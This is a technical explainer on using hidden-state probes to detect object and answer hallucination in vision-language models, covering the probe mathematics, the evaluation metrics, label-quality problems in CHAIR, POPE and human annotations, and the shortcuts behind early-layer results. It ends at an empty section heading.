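# Hidden-state probes for detecting hallucination in vision-language models

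## What a hidden-state probe is and what it predicts

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes a reply, such as a caption, a description or an answer to a question. Sometimes the reply contains things that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. The most studied kind is object hallucination, where the model names an object that isn't in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning system that described a woman "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". A bench would have been plausible in the photograph, but there isn't one.

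A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a vision-language model computes internally and outputs a probability that a given answer or object name is a hallucination. Researchers train it on examples they already know to be hallucinated or correct, without changing the vision-language model. Because the probe needs those internal numbers, nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of it from models with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters.

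### One image and one question through the model

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a good example because many of the studies use it and its parts are simple. Suppose it receives the photograph of the woman and the question "Is there a bench in the image?"

The image encoder runs first. It comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the photograph, resized to 336 × 336 pixels, into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. A projection then converts these vectors into the form the language model takes as input. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a single trained matrix $W$, so the encoder's vectors $Z$ become $H = WZ$. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a small two-layer network instead. Both methods produce a row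 of image tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those that stand for words. The language model handles them as if they were extra words in the prompt.

The number of image tokens depends on the model's design. *Visual Funnel* (2025) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses 576, with InstructBLIP, which compresses the image into 32 learned vectors.

The image tokens and the words of the question then go through the language model, or decoder, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers. Each layer computes a new vector of 4,096 numbers at every position, and that vector is the hidden state, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. A layer works in two steps. In the attention step, each position gathers information from other positions, in proportions that the model calculates afresh for each input:

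$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer derives from the hidden states at positions $i$ and $j$. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. Each layer has many attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel. In the second step, a feed-forward network transforms the hidden state at each position separately.

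The sum in that formula stops at $i$, so the hidden state at a position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. When the image precedes the question, the hidden states at the image tokens therefore can't depend on the question. The last query token, which is the final position of the prompt, is the first position whose hidden state can depend on both the whole image and the whole question.

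The model uses the last layer's hidden state at that position to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, say "Yes", appends it to the input and repeats the procedure for the next one. It generates captions in the same way. The hidden state used to predict "bench" is therefore one position before "bench", which gets hidden states of its own only after the model has written it.

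With around 600 positions and 32 layers, a single short question produces some 19,000 hidden states. A probe usually reads one of them.

### The probe itself

The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds everything up with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

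Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make $p$ high on examples labelled as hallucinations ($y = 1$) and low on the rest ($y = 0$). It does this by minimising the sum of $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ over the training set. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this means fitting 4,097 numbers. The model's own billions of parameters stay frozen, so training the probe does not change the model's output.

A multilayer probe can draw a curved boundary through the space of hidden states, while a linear probe can draw only a flat one. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) passes the hidden state through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units before the final probability. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this probe has about 2.3 million weights. That is a tiny fraction of the model's size, but far more weights than a linear probe has to fit from a few thousand labelled examples.

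The main attraction of a probe is that it takes little extra computation. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the rival approaches: have a separate evaluator model check the text, sample several answers and compare them, or run the model on both original and altered inputs. A probe needs no evaluator model and reuses hidden states that the vision-language model has already computed. Kogilathota and colleagues extracted hidden states for 10,000 questions from eight models, and trained all their probes, in about 10 hours on one consumer graphics card. The 10 hours don't include generating and judging the answers, which is necessary to make the training labels.

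A probe requires access to the model's hidden states. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that outsiders cannot read these states if the model's owner offers it only through a closed interface.

### An answer or an object mention

Papers on "hallucination detection" use probes for two rather different jobs.

One use of a probe is to predict whether an answer will be wrong. Each question about an image gets one label. Kogilathota and colleagues collect the vision-language model's full answer, have a language model compare it with the reference answer, and record 1 if the answer contains any hallucination and 0 otherwise. The probe predicts that label from hidden states computed before the vision-language model writes its first word. The label covers wrong colours and wrong counts as well as invented objects.

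The other task is to predict whether an object that the model names in a caption is absent from the image. Each object mention gets its own label, so a caption that names a woman, a phone and a bench has three labels. If only the bench is absent from the image, the detector should flag only the bench. Chen and colleagues, for example, score each object at the first token of its name, the first time it appears in the caption.

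Strong results for answer-level probes are little evidence that mention-level probes work well, and vice versa. An answer-level probe can detect a false "no", where the model denies that a visible object is present. A mention-level probe can't detect this error because an object left out of the caption has no token to score. But an answer-level probe gives the whole reply one label, so a user can't learn from it which objects in the reply to distrust.

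### The usual test sets

Most of the images come from COCO, a dataset of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). Its 2014 release has outlines for 80 types of object, and each image has five human-written captions.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, a procedure that uses those annotations to label captions. It checks each object word in a caption against the objects the annotators recorded, and counts an unmatched object as a hallucination. CHAIR also refers to two rates computed from these counts. CHAIR-i is the share of object mentions that are hallucinations, and CHAIR-s is the share of captions with at least one. The bench caption names three objects and gets one wrong, so its CHAIR-i is 0.33.

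In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduce POPE, which uses questions of the form "Is there a bench in the image?" instead of captions. They ask about present and absent objects in equal numbers. They choose the absent ones at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture (the "adversarial" setting).

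AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), has 1,004 images and tests models on both free description and yes/no questions. It covers whether objects are present, what attributes they have, and whether two objects touch.

An answer-level probe has to find the model's errors, and the number of errors varies from model to model. Half of POPE's questions have the correct answer "yes" and half "no", but that doesn't mean a model will get half of them wrong. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random setting, so nearly all its errors were wrong "yes" answers.

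### How to score a detector

Suppose a model names ten objects across a few captions, and two of them, a bench and a fork, are hallucinations. The base rate, the share of named objects that are hallucinated, is 20%. A probe scores the bench at 0.9, a real dog at 0.7, a real cup at 0.6, the fork at 0.5, and the other six real objects lower.

Using these scores to flag hallucinations requires choosing a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the bench, so precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 100% and recall (the share of hallucinations caught) is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches both hallucinations but also flags the dog and the cup, so recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 50%. Accuracy isn't much help here, because a detector that never flags anything would be right 80% of the time.

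AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has two hallucinations and eight correct items, which make 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The bench scores higher than the correct item in all eight of its pairs and the fork in six of its eight, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

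AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is close to average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a hallucination appears. The bench is at rank 1 (precision 1/1) and the fork is at rank 4 (2/4), so the average precision is 0.75.

If the model named ten times as many real objects, with their scores spread in the same proportions, and still only two hallucinated ones, the probe would tell the two kinds apart just as well as before.

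| | 2 hallucinations in 10 mentions | 2 hallucinations in 82 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 2.4% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Precision when the probe catches both | 50% | 9% |

AUROC doesn't move, while a user who wants both hallucinations caught now gets ten false alarms for each correct flag. This is roughly why Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend precision and recall when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They write the two measures in matching form:

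$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

In both, $t$ runs over the scores of the hallucinations, $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of correct items that score above $t$, $F(t)$ is the share of all items the detector would flag at that threshold, and $\pi$ is the base rate. Dividing by $F(t)$ penalizes a false alarm near the top of the ranking more than one further down. They argue that whether this is desirable depends on the use, and that the rarity of hallucinations isn't enough to decide it. Someone who will check only the few most suspicious objects should care about the top of the list.

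Readers can interpret an AUPRC only if they know the base rate, which is also the score that guessing would get. In the captions that Chen and colleagues tested, the base rate ran from 15% for Gemma-4-E4B to 26% for InstructBLIP-7B, so an AUPRC of 0.40 would be a better result for Gemma-4-E4B.

### From text to images

The method came from work on text-only language models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran each statement through two frozen models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, recorded the hidden states, and trained a small network on them to tell true statements from false ones. They tested the network on a topic left out of its training, so that it couldn't rely on the vocabulary of one subject. Half the statements were true, and average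 accuracy at the best layer reached 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b itself to judge the statements, after showing it a few worked examples, gave about 54%.

The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, which is the case that matters for catching hallucinations. On 245 of these sentences, accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and it reached 71% only after the researchers reset the threshold using some of the same sentences. With the original threshold, the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it might be classifying any plausible-sounding sentence as true. Object hallucinations are typically plausible too, so a probe meant to detect them could make the same mistake.

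Those statements were true or false of the world at large, but CH-Wang and colleagues studied grounded generation, where the model has a source in its prompt and a hallucination is anything the source doesn't support. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations from a supplied fact, and wrote restaurant descriptions from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response. The best probes detected responses containing a hallucination with F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 on the three tasks, against 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 for an expert human. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because 70% of the dialogue responses contained a hallucination, and a suitably weighted coin flip scored 0.79.

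The same study found that hidden states from the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, reading text that the 13B version had written, worked about as well as the 13B model's own. So the signal can't come only from the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text; at least part of it is available to any similar model that reads the source and the response. The probes also did poorly on tasks they hadn't trained on, and a probe trained on real hallucinations in news summaries scored an F1 of 0.17 on errors that people had inserted by hand. CH-Wang and colleagues left open whether broader training data would fix this or whether no common signal exists.

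The task is nearly the same when the source is a photograph instead of a news article: to judge whether the source supports the response. In 2024, *MetaToken*, an early detector for image descriptions, used CHAIR to label each object mention as true or hallucinated. By 2026, Kogilathota and colleagues were reading hidden states before the model wrote anything.

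## Where the hallucination labels come from

A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels encode. If the labels always mark "orange" in "orange cat" as a hallucinated fruit, the probe can learn to flag the word "orange", and a test set labeled the same way will count those flags as correct. Researchers have taken labels from object lists, written descriptions, object detectors, language models and paid annotators, and each source introduces different kinds of errors.

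### Matching words against COCO

CHAIR labels captions with a script, so it needs neither a model nor a person to judge them. The script reduces each word in a caption to its dictionary form, so that "benches" becomes "bench", and looks the result up in a table of synonyms for COCO's 80 object types. It then compares the objects it finds with the annotations.

The script matches words without regard to their meaning. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) measured how this affects the labels for captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for 500 COCO images. The official script flagged 440 objects as hallucinated, but in 127 of these cases the caption had not claimed that the object was there. Most of the 127 were "orange" used as a colour. Others were verb forms. The script reduces "seated" to "seat", which it counts as a chair, and "tied" to "tie".

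Wang and Lai then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, look at the images for the remaining 313 cases. It judged each case twice, without seeing COCO's annotation.

| What lay behind the 440 official hallucinations | Cases |
|---|---|
| "Orange" as a colour | 80 |
| A verb or other form that isn't a noun | 44 |
| A negated object ("no dog"), or another miscount | 3 |
| A noun with a different meaning, such as "vessel sink" counted as a boat | 114 |
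| An object that is in the image, or a borderline member of its category | 74 |
| Inconsistent or unclear verdicts | 67 |
| An object judged absent both times | 58 |

The judge confirmed only 13% of the official hallucinations in both passes. It is fallible too, since its two passes agreed on just 82% of the items. But of the 35 control objects that COCO lists as present, it rejected none twice, so it wasn't accepting or rejecting everything.

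These proportions don't apply to every model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first kind of check removed only 9 of 431 hallucinations. Its captions average 92 words, compared with 318 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and they rarely use "orange" as a colour. The low number of removals is reassuring for the many probe studies that use LLaVA-1.5-7B, although Wang and Lai did not repeat the image check on its COCO captions.

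CHAIR also misses hallucinations, because it can't label an object outside its vocabulary. COCO has no category for lamps, so an invented lamp gets no label. AMBER has the same problem with its own object list. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked every noun in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 AMBER images, it confirmed 312 hallucinations, 153 of them outside the official list.

### Comparing with a written description

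Many images have a description but no list of objects. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) had vision-language models write new descriptions of 3,439 images that already had detailed ones. It treated each noun in the new text as an object mention and labelled the mention a hallucination if the object did not appear in the reference description.

This removes the limit of 80 types, but even a detailed description leaves things out. If the reference for the woman on the phone doesn't mention her handbag, a correct mention of the handbag gets labelled a hallucination. Descriptions probably omit small and unremarkable objects most often. A probe trained on the labels could partly learn to recognise things that descriptions tend to skip.

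*Beyond the Global Scores* uses GPT-4o instead of CHAIR to label hallucinations, on the grounds that CHAIR often misses words or returns too many when their meaning is ambiguous. GPT-4o receives COCO's object list, several captions of the image and the vision-language model's description. It then lists the objects in the description that appear in neither the object list nor the captions. In one example from the prompt, the description mentions two bowls, one of vegetables and one of meat. The object list and the caption mention only a bowl, broccoli and carrots, so the expected output is "meat".

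CHAIR could not have labelled the meat, because meat isn't a COCO category. GPT-4o handles wording better than a synonym table does, but its prompt contains only text, so it can't check whether an object missing from the references is in the image. Nothing in that text rules out a second bowl with meat in it.

### Object detectors, and one caption labelled twice

A detector can check the image itself. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had a language model extract the objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. They then ran three open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for any object that the user names in words. A logistic regression combines the three confidences, each written $c$, into a probability that the object exists:

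$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.73 + 2.67\,c_{\text{YOLO-World}} + 1.61\,c_{\text{Grounding DINO}} + 2.27\,c_{\text{TagCLIP}}$$

If none of the three detectors finds the object, $p$ is 0.15, so a real object that every detector misses will look like a hallucination. The label also depends on which detector finds the object. If YOLO-World alone reports it with confidence 0.9, $p$ rises to 0.66, but the same confidence from Grounding DINO alone gives only 0.43.

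Sun and colleagues wanted a label for every token, so they extended these verdicts to the surrounding text. They first labelled every token accurate. Then they changed the label to inaccurate for every sentence that mentioned an object absent from the image. Finally, for each object that was present, they changed the label back to accurate for the phrase around it, up to the nearest comma or full stop.

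Wang and Lai reproduce a LLaVA-1.5-7B caption that describes a man leaning against a refrigerator and names bottles, a bowl, a microwave and a cup. Of these six objects, COCO's annotators recorded the person, the refrigerator and the bottles. The two methods would produce different labels even if the detectors agreed with COCO about all six objects and the extractor listed no others.

| Word in the caption | CHAIR | Sun and colleagues' rules |
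|---|---|---|
| man, refrigerator, bottles | real | accurate |
| bowl | hallucination | accurate |
| microwave, cup | hallucination | inaccurate |
| "surface", in the sentence about the cup | no label | inaccurate |

The bowl in the phrase "including multiple bottles and a bowl" is not in the photograph, so the sentence is labeled inaccurate. The bottles are in the photograph, so the whole phrase is then relabeled accurate, including the bowl. The cup is the only object in its sentence, and every word of that sentence is labeled inaccurate.

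Sun and colleagues designed the labels to score whole sentences, and they acknowledge that the rules weaken fine-grained judgements. The bowl example is a serious problem for a mention-level probe, because captions often list real and invented objects together.

### Language models as judges

A language model can supply the labels for answer-level probes. Kogilathota and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the reference answer. To check the labels, three experts independently labelled 200 examples. They agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of the examples.

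That is a good result on a fairly easy task. About two-thirds of the questions were yes/no questions, and the judge was given the correct answer. The remaining 3% still matters because hallucinations were rare. Averaged over the eight models, they made up 6% to 13% of answers, depending on the type of question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GPT-4 labelled only about 15 of 1,720 answers to questions about relationships (0.87%) as hallucinations. If it also mislabelled 3% of the 1,720, it made about 50 mistakes, more than three times the number of hallucinations it reported.

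Judges can also follow different standards. Kogilathota and colleagues used lenient criteria to avoid false alarms. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule with a vision-language judge, which also receives the image. The judge assigns probabilities to three verdicts: the image and reference answer support the answer, they contradict it, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. The answer is labeled a hallucination if the last two probabilities add up to more than the first. An answer with 45% for support, 40% for insufficient evidence and only 15% for contradiction is therefore labeled a hallucination. Tong and colleagues had people check 100 answers per dataset, but the agreement figures exclude ambiguous questions and faulty references, so they describe the clearer cases.

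Judges do much worse without a reference answer. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, gave Gemma-3-27B an image, a question and a model's answer, and had it choose among five types of error or none. They counted its choice as correct if it matched that of any one of three human annotators. Accuracy still ranged from 40% to 68%, depending on the language and on which model had written the answer. Choosing among six options is harder than saying yes or no, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 97%. But the judge also did poorly at the simpler task of telling whether an answer contained any hallucination, flagging many answers that the annotators accepted and missing many hallucinations that they found.

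### Errors in POPE's answers

A judge that relies on reference answers repeats any mistakes in them. Kogilathota and colleagues' questions include 1,230 from POPE, whose usual version takes its answers from COCO's annotations. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 images in that version and agree on new labels.

Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The wrong ones were mostly cases where the annotators had overlooked something, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

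Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1 score.

The effect on a probe's training data could be even larger, because the probe learns from the model's errors. Under the original labels, Ovis2-8B gave 210 false "no" answers and 76 false "yes" answers per 3,000 questions. Under the corrected labels, the counts were 64 and 77. At least half of its recorded errors were therefore correct or debatable answers, which a probe trained on the original labels would have learned as hallucinations.

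Missing annotations distort CHAIR labels more than the 1.7% figure suggests. In Wang and Lai's image check, 74 of 313 supposed hallucinations (nearly a quarter) were either borderline cases or objects that COCO's annotators had missed. CHAIR counts a missing annotation as a hallucination only if a model names the object, and models are more likely to name objects that are really there. Annotation gaps therefore affect many of the hallucination labels, even though they are rare overall.

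### People marking spans

Span labels show which part of an answer is wrong. *HalLoc* (2025) has token-level labels for hallucinated objects, attributes, relationships and scenes. Tong and colleagues report that it has about 155,000 samples.

Mickus and colleagues paid annotators to mark hallucinations character by character. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese, each marked by three annotators. Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of the answers, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. SHEEP is the basis of SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition for hallucination detectors. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) explains that many of the questions are meant to provoke errors, either by resting on a false premise or by asking about odd objects such as a three-legged cat. Hallucination rates in SHEEP are therefore a poor guide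 to the rates in ordinary use.

*Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives an example of the labels. A model writes "There are five apples and a banana" about a picture of exactly three apples. The annotators might mark "five" as miscounting and "a banana" as invention.

With real answers, annotators can agree that a model invented something but disagree about which words to mark. In one French example, the model is asked what a black sheep is doing and answers that it is grazing with its head bent down. Of the three annotators, one marked the entire response as invented, another marked two long spans and the third marked four shorter ones.

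Annotators often disagree about which text is hallucinated. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% to 86% of the characters labeled as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators included correct details that accompanied an error, and some marked facts that were true but hard to verify from the picture, such as a correctly inferred location. SHEEP's guidelines do count unverifiable claims as hallucinations, unless they are hedged with a phrase such as "it looks like".

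A researcher who trains a probe on SHEEP therefore has to decide how many annotators must mark a span before it counts as a hallucination. According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), 74.7% of the English training responses contain at least one marked span when a single annotator is enough. Requiring two would discard most of the marked text. It isn't obvious which rule is better, because a lone annotator may have noticed something the others missed.

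Human labels are also hard to reuse for probes because they belong to text that a particular model wrote. A researcher who wants to probe a different model must make it read that text instead of writing its own. Sun and colleagues avoided this by automatically labelling LLaVA-1.5-7B's own captions, because they expected hidden states to be too specific to each model. CH-Wang and colleagues successfully reused one Llama 2 model's text with two others, but the three models were closely related.

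### What wrong labels do to a measured AUROC

Suppose that a share $a$ of the items labelled as hallucinations are really correct, and a share $b$ of the items labelled correct are really hallucinations. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac12 + (1 - a - b)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right)$$

AUROC compares each item labelled as a hallucination with each item labelled as not one. A pair counts normally if both labels are right and backwards if both are wrong. If only one label is wrong, the two items are really of the same kind, so either is equally likely to score higher. Random labelling mistakes therefore pull AUROC towards 0.5. For example, if 127 of 440 hallucination labels are wrong and all the other labels are right, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.78.

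Wang and Lai's results show that real label errors aren't random. In their image check, the judge called 99 of the 313 cases absent at least once. If only those 99 were hallucinations and the other labels were randomly wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.66. Yet Wang and Lai report AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for asking the same model, in a separate prompt, whether the object is in the image. This is probably because the method and CHAIR make some of the same mistakes. For the "vessel sink", the separate prompt asks about a boat, and the model's correct answer that there isn't one matches the wrong label.

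A probe can learn such labeling mistakes even more directly. The hidden state at a mention carries information about the word itself, so a probe can learn that "orange" usually has a hallucination label. Label errors then raise its measured AUROC instead of lowering it. Finding out whether label errors have raised or lowered the score requires a test set whose labels someone has checked against the images.

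### Rare hallucinations and balanced training sets

In the captions that Duan and colleagues collected from MiniGPT-4, about 5.6% of tokens named an object, and about 10% of those were hallucinations. Only about one token in 180 was hallucinated, so a classifier trained on such data could learn never to flag anything. Duan and colleagues therefore built a balanced set, with 2,716 MiniGPT-4 hidden states from hallucinated tokens and 2,716 from non-hallucinated ones.

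Balancing gives the probe enough hallucinations to learn from, but it also teaches the probe that half of all mentions are hallucinations. Its probabilities will be too high wherever hallucinations are rarer. If $p$ is the output of a probe trained on balanced data and $\pi$ is the base rate in use, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

$$p' = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)}$$

If a probe is trained on balanced data but the base rate of hallucination is 10%, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. For a linear probe, the correction is to add $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ to the constant $b$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. At 10%, this subtracts about 2.2. The correction assumes that the researchers chose the balanced examples at random within each class and that the probe's probabilities were calibrated on the balanced data. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so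 the problem doesn't show up in AUROC.

Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are in the data. At a strict threshold, Duan and colleagues' detector flagged hallucinated mentions at almost 20 times the rate of correct ones. About 95% of such flags would be right on balanced data, but only about 69% if 10% of mentions were hallucinated.

The correction needs a base rate, which also depends on the labels. With the official CHAIR script, the base rate for Qwen3-VL-8B is 27%, counting each object once per image. Keeping only the hallucinations that Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed twice, and dropping the other disputed cases, lowers it to about 5%. An output of 0.9 from a balanced probe then corresponds to a 77% chance of hallucination with the CHAIR labels, or 30% with the filtered ones.

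Adjusting the threshold on new data can help if the data resemble what the probe will run on. Mickus and colleagues trained a detector on internal signals from LLaVA-NeXT to label the tokens in SHEEP. Its F1 was only about 0.2, largely because it flagged too many correct tokens. Choosing a new threshold on answers by people or by any of four other models raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.08, but choosing it on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered F1 on every source they tested.

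## Predicting an error before the answer is written

If a probe could flag an error before the model writes its first word, the system could refuse to answer, ask for a better photograph or pass the question to a stronger model. Kogilathota and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict errors this early from hidden states.

The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks: 3,926 from AMBER, 2,784 from HaloQuest (trick questions), 1,230 from POPE, 885 from MME (a mix of perception and reasoning), 617 from HallusionBench (visual illusions) and 558 from MathVista (mathematics problems with pictures). About a fifth of the questions need open-ended answers.

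For each of eight models, they trained separate probes on three inputs: the average of the image encoder's output vectors, the hidden state at the last image token, and the hidden state at the last query token. They read both tokens at five depths, from the first decoder layer to the last. They trained these multilayer probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 2,000. These are the AUROCs:

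| Model | Image encoder | Last image token, last layer | Last query token, first layer | ¼ depth | ½ depth | ¾ depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
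| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Probes on the last query token at the last layer score 0.90 to 0.93 in seven models but only 0.61 in FastVLM-7B, where no other layer does much better. This is odd because the last query token can draw on the image tokens, and a probe on the last image token scores 0.70. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM combines image and text less thoroughly, but they didn't test this.

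A probe on the image encoder's features predicts Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.79, even though those features can't depend on the question. Perhaps some pictures are harder than others. The probe could also be identifying the benchmark from the picture and predicting errors from that benchmark's error rate. MathVista diagrams, for example, look very different from COCO photographs.

The differences between the later depths are too small to interpret with much confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on about 6% of the questions, so the test set contains only roughly 115 hallucinations. With so few, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, and all the results come from a single random seed.

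Probes on the last query token did worse on some kinds of question. Averaged over the eight models, they scored 0.708 on relationships between objects, 0.694 on knowledge and identity (such as celebrities and landmarks), and 0.456 on temporal and video questions. The temporal and video figure is very uncertain because there were only 170 such questions, so a test set of one fifth would contain about 34. The relationship figure is also uncertain, because such a test set would contain only about three of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relationship hallucinations.

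It isn't clear whether the probes do better on objects or on attributes. The results list 0.878 for objects and 0.804 for attributes, but the question counts listed for the two categories are the reverse of those in the dataset's description, so the category names may be swapped.

### Recognising the kind of question

The average hallucination rate in these data was 47% on temporal and video questions, 21% on knowledge and identity questions, and 7% on attribute recognition questions. A probe could therefore predict errors better than chance by recognising the kind of question, without detecting whether the model could answer that particular one.

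SmolVLM2-2.2B, for example, has hallucination rates of about 20%, 10%, 8% and 3% on the four broad question types. A detector that scored each question by the hallucination rate for its type would have an AUROC of 0.67 without reading any hidden states. Finer distinctions, such as the benchmark or the answer format, could raise the AUROC further.

The random split does not rule out this shortcut, because all six benchmarks supply both training and test questions. It may also put the same image in both sets. Kogilathota and colleagues balanced the split by hallucination type but describe no rule for keeping questions about one image together. AMBER has about four questions per image, so without such a rule, nearly every AMBER test question would share its image with a training question.

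If the probe benefits from recognizing the kind of question, its AUROC should fall when it ranks only questions of the same kind. At the last query token, average AUROC falls from 0.873 on all the questions together to about 0.81 within the four broad question types, weighted by their size. It is also below 0.873 in each of the eight subject areas, but it is 0.86 in the two largest, which contain 60% of the questions. Broad subject matter therefore can't explain most of the result, though differences between benchmarks or answer formats within an area still might.

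The first-layer results are the most suspicious. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Phi-4-VL, a probe on the last query token scores 0.86 at the first layer, and no later layer improves on that by more than 0.07. After one attention step, a hidden state is not much more than a weighted mixture of the prompt's words and image tokens. That is enough to distinguish "Is there a ..." from "How many ...", but probably not enough to determine whether the photograph contains a bench, let alone whether the model will get the answer wrong.

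The most likely explanation is that most of the 0.86 reflects the kind of question asked, but this is an inference. The image may also contribute, since the vision encoder's features alone give 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.77 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, though only 0.62 for Phi-4-VL.

The 0.50 for LLaVA-Next-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B at the same depth may simply result from the prompt format. Chat formats usually end every prompt with the same few tokens, so the last position holds the same vector for every question until the first attention step. Kogilathota and colleagues call this depth layer 1 in their description and layer 0 in their results, so they may have read different models at slightly different points.

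*Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026), by contrast, uses questions that vary much less. It tests models that take text, images and audio on questions whose correct answer is always "no", so every "yes" is a hallucination. A probe at layer 1 scores about 0.50, while a probe at a selected later layer averages 0.94 on POPE across three models. The probe estimates which type of input dominates the response, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, the lack of an early signal on such uniform questions fits the inference about question type.

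### Controls for the shortcut

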